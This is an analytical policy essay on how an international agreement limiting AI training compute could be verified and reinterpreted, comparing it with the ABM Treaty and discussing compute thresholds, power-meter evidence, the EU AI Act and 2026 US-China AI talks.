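Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, give another reason to expect difficulty. They examined 24 military technologies and asked how easily an outsider could tell each one's military use from its civilian use. That depends on what the technology looks like, how countries develop it, where and how they deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. They also asked how widely each technology was used. Inspecting a widely used technology is riskier, because inspectors may learn about much more than the item they came to check.

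Vaynman and Volpe call the worst combination the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widespread. They place anti-satellite weapons there, and three rounds of superpower talks on those weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock with one to sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. According to Vaynman and Volpe, limits on strategic air defence avoided this problem because the systems were easy enough to recognise that each country could rely on its own intelligence.

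Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. They suggest that governments try to regulate harmful behaviour instead of capabilities, but admit that governments could then respond only after the harm had occurred. That is a serious drawback if the aim is to prevent a dangerous model from existing.

Their pessimism applies less well to a limit on training compute. Their study covered weapons and the vehicles that carry them but left out components such as microprocessors, so it did not test a case like this one. Compliance with such a limit would also depend on how much training a site had done, whether for military or civilian use, so inspectors would not need to tell the two apart. The work on power meters suggests that outsiders can at least partly measure the amount of training.

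Uses that look alike can also become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a missile freeze, partly because they launched missiles and space rockets from similar pads. By the early 1970s they kept their missiles in underground silos, and the problem had largely gone away. Negotiators can create a visible difference on purpose, as they did in the ABM Treaty by restricting where early-warning radars could be built and which way they could face.

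A comparable rule for AI would require inference sites to have slow connections between their chips, since training a large model depends on exchanging data quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lists this as an option. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it promising because existing technology would probably be enough and operators would find it harder to fake than other simple measures, but also notes numerous drawbacks. If the 100,000-chip site had fast connections, it would break such a rule whatever its owner said about its purpose, much as the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the rule on location.

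A design rule works only while the banned activity needs the banned design. The draft treaty's approach assumes that training and inference will remain distinct, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this boundary may become unreliable. Models can become more capable by using more computing to answer a question, and developers can improve them after the main training run. A site that ran only inference might therefore produce abilities that the agreement was meant to prevent, even if the legal meaning of the agreement's compute limit stayed the same.

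### How ready are the methods?

Early research on verifying AI agreements borrowed from nuclear arms control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear treaties had overcome. Governments would need secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing private data. He also advised them to start early with a limited verification system they could strengthen later, because the strongest nuclear systems had all followed weaker ones.

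Two years later, Baker and colleagues identified six sources of evidence, each of which could in principle verify an agreement without the others.

| Source of evidence | What it would contribute | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of each chip's activity | Unsolved security problems; owners might have to replace existing chips |
| Taps on the network | A check on the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
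| Power meters and similar sensors | A check that declared work matches total computing | Needs new sensors and trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Secret information about hidden sites and uses | Other countries cannot easily confirm it |

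The technology in the first three rows is the least ready. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around it until researchers make substantial progress, but that governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews with relatively little preparation. They treat satellite images only as a supplement. Their assessment is a working paper that had not been through formal peer review, and it covers only activities that use thousands of chips for months. That easily includes the 100,000-chip site but would exclude many smaller ones.

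The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) was somewhat more optimistic, despite deliberately pessimistic assumptions. According to a summary by IAPS, an AI policy institute, one scheme in the study would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres. It would also require a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where they could run sensitive calculations without revealing the contents. The initiative judged that some AI agreements would be roughly as verifiable as older agreements about sensitive information and dual-use resources.

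By 2026 researchers had moved from proposals to small-scale experiments. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a probe that measured the current flowing to a single Nvidia H200 chip. A program used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, including for AI models it had not seen before. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but a meter for a whole site would measure the combined power of thousands of chips, which would give much less detail.

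Complete systems are further off. The 2026 paper on hardware-level governance describes the most ambitious devices for overseeing chips as still at an early design stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says the company is building a pilot system to repeat declared computations, but Amodo is a hardware firm with a commercial interest in the field. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that the US government and industry form a consortium to build and deploy prototypes, and that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

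With methods at this stage, an agreement would need a rule for cases that the evidence did not settle. The ABM Treaty had none, so the Soviet Union kept building at Krasnoyarsk for four years while the two governments argued. Under the 2025 draft treaty, if the technical body could not rule out banned work with sufficient confidence, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Stalling would then hurt the operator more than the accuser. But any false alarm could shut down an innocent business, so governments would be unlikely to accept the rule until the methods had proved accurate at real sites.

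### Where the comparison breaks down

The Soviet government ordered the Krasnoyarsk radar and knew what it was for. But private companies own many of the largest AI data centres and may rent chips to customers in other countries, so a government could be honestly mistaken about what a data centre on its territory was doing. The ABM Treaty's method of asking the other government for an explanation is therefore less useful here, unless that government can compel the company to answer.

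Private ownership might also make inspections easier. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous at sites run by civilian firms with no role in national security, because fewer military secrets are nearby. This would apply to a data centre that served only shoppers and office workers but not to one that also served an army or an intelligence agency, and the same company might run both.

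The number of countries also matters. For most of its life, the ABM Treaty had two parties, each with its own satellites and a large intelligence service. An AI agreement would have to cover every country with enough chips to break it, and most could not check the others on their own. They might rely on an international inspectorate, which Coe and Vaynman think could ease the conflict between openness and security if all sides trusted it. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses whether 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, could be used for AI.

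According to Baker, the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. An AI inspectorate that watched the 100,000-chip site closely could likewise miss banned training that the owner did elsewhere.

The strongest objection to the comparison is that the ABM Treaty provided for no inspections, whereas an AI agreement could include declarations, meters and resident inspectors from the start. Krasnoyarsk may therefore make violations look harder to detect than they would be under an AI agreement. But inspections would probably not have ended that dispute much sooner. The American visit in 1987 did not end it, because by then the two sides mainly disagreed about what the Soviet Union should receive in return, which inspections could not have settled. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic political change, such as a new leader, can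 open the way to arms control, sometimes with intensive verification. Politics may therefore matter as much for an AI agreement as progress in measuring power use.

A violation discovered late would also be harder to put right. Demolishing the Krasnoyarsk radar could restore the lost warning time, but if a data centre were switched off after a banned training run, its owner would still have the model. The owner could keep copies on ordinary storage drives, which are far easier to hide than a radar or 100,000 chips.

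## How could a government reinterpret an AI agreement, and what would limit that?

Even if inspectors measured a data centre's computing perfectly, governments might disagree about which computing an agreement limited, and so about whether the data centre's owner had broken it. A government that wanted to escape a limit on AI could withdraw, as George W. Bush did from the ABM Treaty. It could also stay in and claim that the limit had never covered the method its companies now used, as Reagan's officials did with lasers when the ABM Treaty was thirteen years old. An AI agreement might face this problem much sooner, because AI developers change their methods so quickly.

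### What governments had agreed by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limited how powerful an AI model anyone could build. The closest thing to a treaty was the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024, and its signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada and Japan. Two years later it was still not in force, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio. It needed five ratifications, and only the EU had ratified it.

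US and Chinese officials discussed AI in September 2026, Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The announcement did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would disclose, according to the Greek site InfoCom in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other about them.

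Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when they would be negotiated. On the same trip he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency there, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an AI safety "pact" ready for a summit in Manchester a year later. Few people know what form it would take, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting.

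The White House accord of 29 September is a voluntary agreement between the American government and six companies, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). On 3 December the companies accepted some deadlines, according to a White House announcement reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). They agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker promise on board oversight, saying they "will aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same January date. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, argued that the accord contained a "giant loophole" over who audits the auditors.

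### Two promises that already have several meanings

On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave two different versions of what Trump and Xi had agreed about military AI. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A drone that chose one target on its own would break the first rule, but its owner could argue that it complied with the second because one strike was not a major action.

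TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that the governments had yet to decide what counted as "major" or how much human participation would be enough. The Chinese account was vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, reported that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems. If the two governments later disagreed, they would have no published joint text to consult.

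The name of the technology is also in dispute. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, his order gives the new term the same scope that "artificial intelligence" has in existing law. But Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that "superintelligence" was already a term of art, and researchers generally use it for AI that far exceeds human abilities. A bill to ban superintelligence, described in Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), targets only one type of AI. A treaty that limited "super intelligence" without defining it could therefore apply even to spam filters, or only to systems that nobody has built.

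The White House said both leaders agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. This difference matters little for a dialogue but could matter a great deal in a treaty, because one government's definition does not bind the other. The United States found this in the 1970s with its own criteria for "tested in an ABM mode".

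### Which terms would cause the most trouble?

| Term | A narrow reading | A wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The first large run that creates a model | Everything that later improves the model, including producing data for it |
| Frontier model | One of the few most capable models at the time | Any model above a fixed level of ability |
| Research | Small experiments | Any work that does not lead to a product |
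| Compute threshold | Operations in the final, successful run | All operations, including failed runs and preparation |

A government looking for more freedom would read an agreement's bans narrowly and its exemptions broadly. If an agreement banned "training" above some size but exempted "research", for example, the government would count few activities as training and many as research. The Reagan administration presented SDI as research, which the ABM Treaty did not restrict. An AI company could likewise call a huge training run an experiment, keep the resulting model to itself and use it to design the next one.

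"Frontier model" is an awkward term because the frontier moves. If it covers only models close to the best available, a dangerous model will no longer be covered once a better one appears, even though it is no less dangerous. Defining the term by a fixed level of ability avoids this problem but requires a test that both sides trust.

Even the unit of measurement leaves some room for argument. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, which are arithmetic on numbers stored in a particular format. Many AI chips can also calculate with whole numbers, and a lawyer who read the term literally could exclude those calculations. Negotiators who anticipated this could close the gap by writing "arithmetic operations of any kind".

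### A cap on pre-training

Suppose two governments agree that nobody in their territory may use more than 10²⁶ FLOP for pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. A company then builds a model with one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and trains it on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. By a common rule of thumb, this takes six operations per parameter for each token:

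6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is just under the cap. The company next spends 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software strengthens whatever led to success. Finally, it lets the model use 10 million tokens to work on a hard question instead of the usual thousand. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so one such answer needs

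2 × 10¹² × 10⁷ = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is ten thousand times as much as a short answer, but still five million times less than the cap. Suppose reinforcement learning makes the model much more capable, and the long answers then let it do something the negotiators had hoped to prevent, such as planning and carrying out a major cyberattack on its own.

| Stage | Cap on pre-training | Cap on all training | Ban on any system with the dangerous ability |
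|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reinforcement learning, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Allowed | Banned | Allowed until the ability appears |
| Very long answers, 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |

The cap on pre-training is the most technology-specific of these rules, and the company complies with it at every stage, so its government does not need to reinterpret anything. The ban on the ability itself works like the narrow interpretation of the ABM Treaty, under which a laser that did an interceptor's job counted as an ABM component, whatever technology it used.

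A real dispute is more likely under the cap on all training. The company's government could argue that "training" meant pre-training when the parties signed, because pre-training then used most of the computing, and that nobody had negotiated about reinforcement learning on this scale. Sofaer's argument about "currently consisting of" took the same form. The other side could reply that reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters just as pre-training does, so the ordinary meaning of "training" covers it. The reply seems the better argument, but a government under pressure could still use the weaker one as long as it was arguable.

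It is harder to decide whether producing long answers counts as training. Running a model doesn't change its parameters, so calling it training would stretch the word. But developers can use a model's answers to train its successor, and a suspicious government could then claim that producing the answers was part of the successor's training. Governments can therefore reinterpret a rule to make it stricter as well as looser. A government might apply the strict reading to a rival's companies and the loose one to its own.

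American export controls have already had a gap of this kind. Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers, but Chinese organisations could still rent computing power from data centres abroad. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict renting too, AsiaOne reported. The department could change its own rules alone, whereas changing a treaty would have required the other side's consent.

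### Defining AI by what it can do

A functional definition lasts longer than a list of methods, but it is harder to check. Power meters and chip records may eventually show roughly how much computing a site has done, but they will not show what the finished model can do. Someone has to test the model, and the result depends on the tools and time the testers get. A developer might also have good reason not to test thoroughly. The Pentagon defended its airborne telescope by pointing to things a radar could do that the telescope could not. A company could similarly argue that its model fails at one step of an attack, even if a user could easily supply that step.

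Timing is also a problem, because a developer may discover a model's dangerous ability only after training, when the owner can already copy the model.

The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches. It is a regulation within the EU and does not cap training, but it puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", defined by comparison with the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities warrant it. The Act's preamble counts pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data towards the total.

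The trillion-parameter model would pass this threshold nine times over during pre-training. The long answers would not count towards the total, but the Commission could still take the model's abilities into account. This works because the Commission has the authority to decide and the EU's courts can review its decisions. The United States and China share no such authority, so in a treaty between them the functional half of the definition would depend on each government's own claims.

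The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) relies more on low limits. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. The company in the example would use 90 times the first limit and 3,000 times the second. Because better methods could make a small amount of computing more dangerous, the draft also restricts research that might lead to superintelligence. Low limits leave a margin for new methods, but governments would have to give up much more. MIRI's team accepts that advances in how developers build AI could still make the agreement less effective.

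### Examples that both sides sign

Some doubt remains about whether the ABM Treaty banned testing a laser in space, because no Soviet negotiator explicitly said in 1971 that it would. The parties to an AI agreement could avoid similar doubt with little effort by signing a list of worked examples. These might show that reinforcement learning counts towards a model's total training compute, and that developers cannot avoid the limit by splitting one run into several and merging the results. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote down what counted as "tested in an ABM mode" only after a dispute about radars at Sary Shagan.

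Secrecy would be an obstacle, as it was in 1971, because AI companies guard their methods closely, but the examples could describe methods in general terms without revealing who was using them. A more serious risk is that a government would treat any method missing from the list as permitted, so the text should say that the list is incomplete. The parties could add to the list later, and under the Vienna Convention their later agreements would count as evidence of what the treaty meant.

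A determined government could still claim that a new method was different from those on a joint list, but it would have to contradict a document it had signed rather than a disputed memory of the talks.

### Who may change the number?

A fixed compute threshold becomes looser as methods improve. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability each year. After three years, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow a model that would have taken eight times as much when the parties signed. To keep the real limit the same, they would have to lower the cap to

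10²⁶ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP

EU lawmakers expected better algorithms and more efficient hardware to make the AI Act's threshold outdated, so they let the Commission change it. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within a few months. MIRI's draft treaty would let a technical body revise the thresholds as conditions changed.

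A body like this would remove one excuse for reinterpretation, that an outdated number left a government no other choice. But its voting rule would be hard to choose. If every party had to agree, as in the Standing Consultative Commission, a country that benefited from the old number could keep it by refusing to discuss a new one. If a majority could decide, it might outlaw work by a country's companies without that country's consent. American critics of the 1997 agreements worried about being outvoted by former Soviet republics, and they would be unlikely to trust an AI body more.

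One way around this is to let the cap fall each year on an agreed schedule unless the parties vote to stop it. Stalling would then keep the limit strict instead of letting it loosen. But the schedule would be a guess about future progress, and if the cap fell too fast, it would ban harmless models and give companies a reason to lobby for withdrawal.

### Laws, courts and review dates

Congress limited use of the broad interpretation mainly by restricting money for tests, and the Senate later attached a condition on interpretation to the INF Treaty. But private investors pay for most AI development, so Congress could not stop a training run by withholding funds. It would have to write the limit into law, with penalties for companies. US courts would then interpret that law, which could make it harder for a president to change the limit's meaning just by announcing a new one.

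Trump's change of vocabulary shows how this kind of check works. He could tell agencies to write "super intelligence" in their own documents, but he could not rewrite existing laws, so his order asked for proposed legislation within 60 days. He has also said the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, will make companies use the term. A binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

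These checks protect the wording of laws and formal rules, but they do little to protect the understanding on military AI, which the Senate has not voted on. No official has explained it to senators under questioning, so a later president could reinterpret it without contradicting any testimony.

Review dates would be of limited help. The ABM Treaty's five-yearly reviews would be far too slow for AI, and the 1988 review failed. An annual meeting would make the parties consider new methods sooner but could not make them agree. An expiry date would put more pressure on them, because the agreement would lapse if they did nothing, but it would also give an advantage to whichever party cared least about keeping the agreement.

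### The case for looser terms

All these safeguards make an agreement more precise but also harder to negotiate. Governments that could never agree on a definition may still accept a general phrase, and each can tell critics at home that it gave nothing away. The negotiators might have taken much longer to settle Article V in 1971 if they had argued about each type of laser that might be developed.

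The Council of Europe's convention is a current example. According to Portfolio, the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls it "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty that is binding in form but so far works mostly as a signal. Its broad terms let governments sign without changing much at home. Governments that sign still have a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. But almost none of the signatories had ratified it two years later, which shows how little a government can take on by signing.

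The political scientist Barbara Koremenos made a more careful case for flexibility in 2001. She argued that governments unsure how an agreement will affect them may prefer to make it temporary and renegotiate once they know more. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ran for 25 years before its members decided in 1995 to extend it indefinitely. This argument fits AI well because nobody knows which country a cap would hurt most in five years. Countries might never sign a permanent, rigid cap, or the first country whose companies it hurt might withdraw. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested in panel remarks quoted by VOA that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

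A treaty can have this kind of flexibility without vague wording. It can define training precisely and still expire after three years or let the parties change its numerical limits together. The ABM Treaty was clear enough about nationwide defence, and it had procedures for amendment and withdrawal. With the broad interpretation, one government made a change alone, without withdrawing or seeking the other party's agreement.

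Defenders of vagueness can fairly reply that joint changes need the other side's consent, which it may refuse. Russia refused in 2000, and the United States left soon afterwards. Reagan's reinterpretation let officials who disliked the treaty keep the United States in it without giving up their ambitions, and may have helped the treaty survive the 1980s. But it was tolerable largely because nobody openly acted on it, whereas an AI company could start using a new exemption the same week.

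### Would other countries have a Senate?

The Soviet Union had no equivalent of Senator Sam Nunn, and China would probably not have one either. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, but the Communist Party controls it, so an open campaign there against the government's reading of a treaty is hard to imagine. Legislatures' powers also vary among democracies. The British Parliament can delay the ratification of a treaty, but it has no established power to hold a later government to what earlier ministers said about the treaty.

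A president might complain, as Reagan's officials did, that the Senate was enforcing limits the other country had never accepted. Chinese negotiators might worry instead that the Senate would block changes both governments had agreed to, because it resisted Reagan's reinterpretation but also never approved the changes Clinton negotiated with Russia. If every new compute threshold needed 67 Senate votes, the treaty would fall behind the technology. The Senate could instead approve the updating procedure once, with limits on how much the body making the updates could change, much as the EU's lawmakers did with their threshold.

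Where a country has no independent legislature or courts, pressure against reinterpreting an agreement has to come from the other parties. The Soviet Union applied such pressure in 1989 by threatening to leave START. An AI agreement could state in advance what the other parties may do if one government reinterprets it alone, such as suspending their own limits. That threat would work only if the government stood to lose more from its rivals being free of their limits than it gained from loosening its own.
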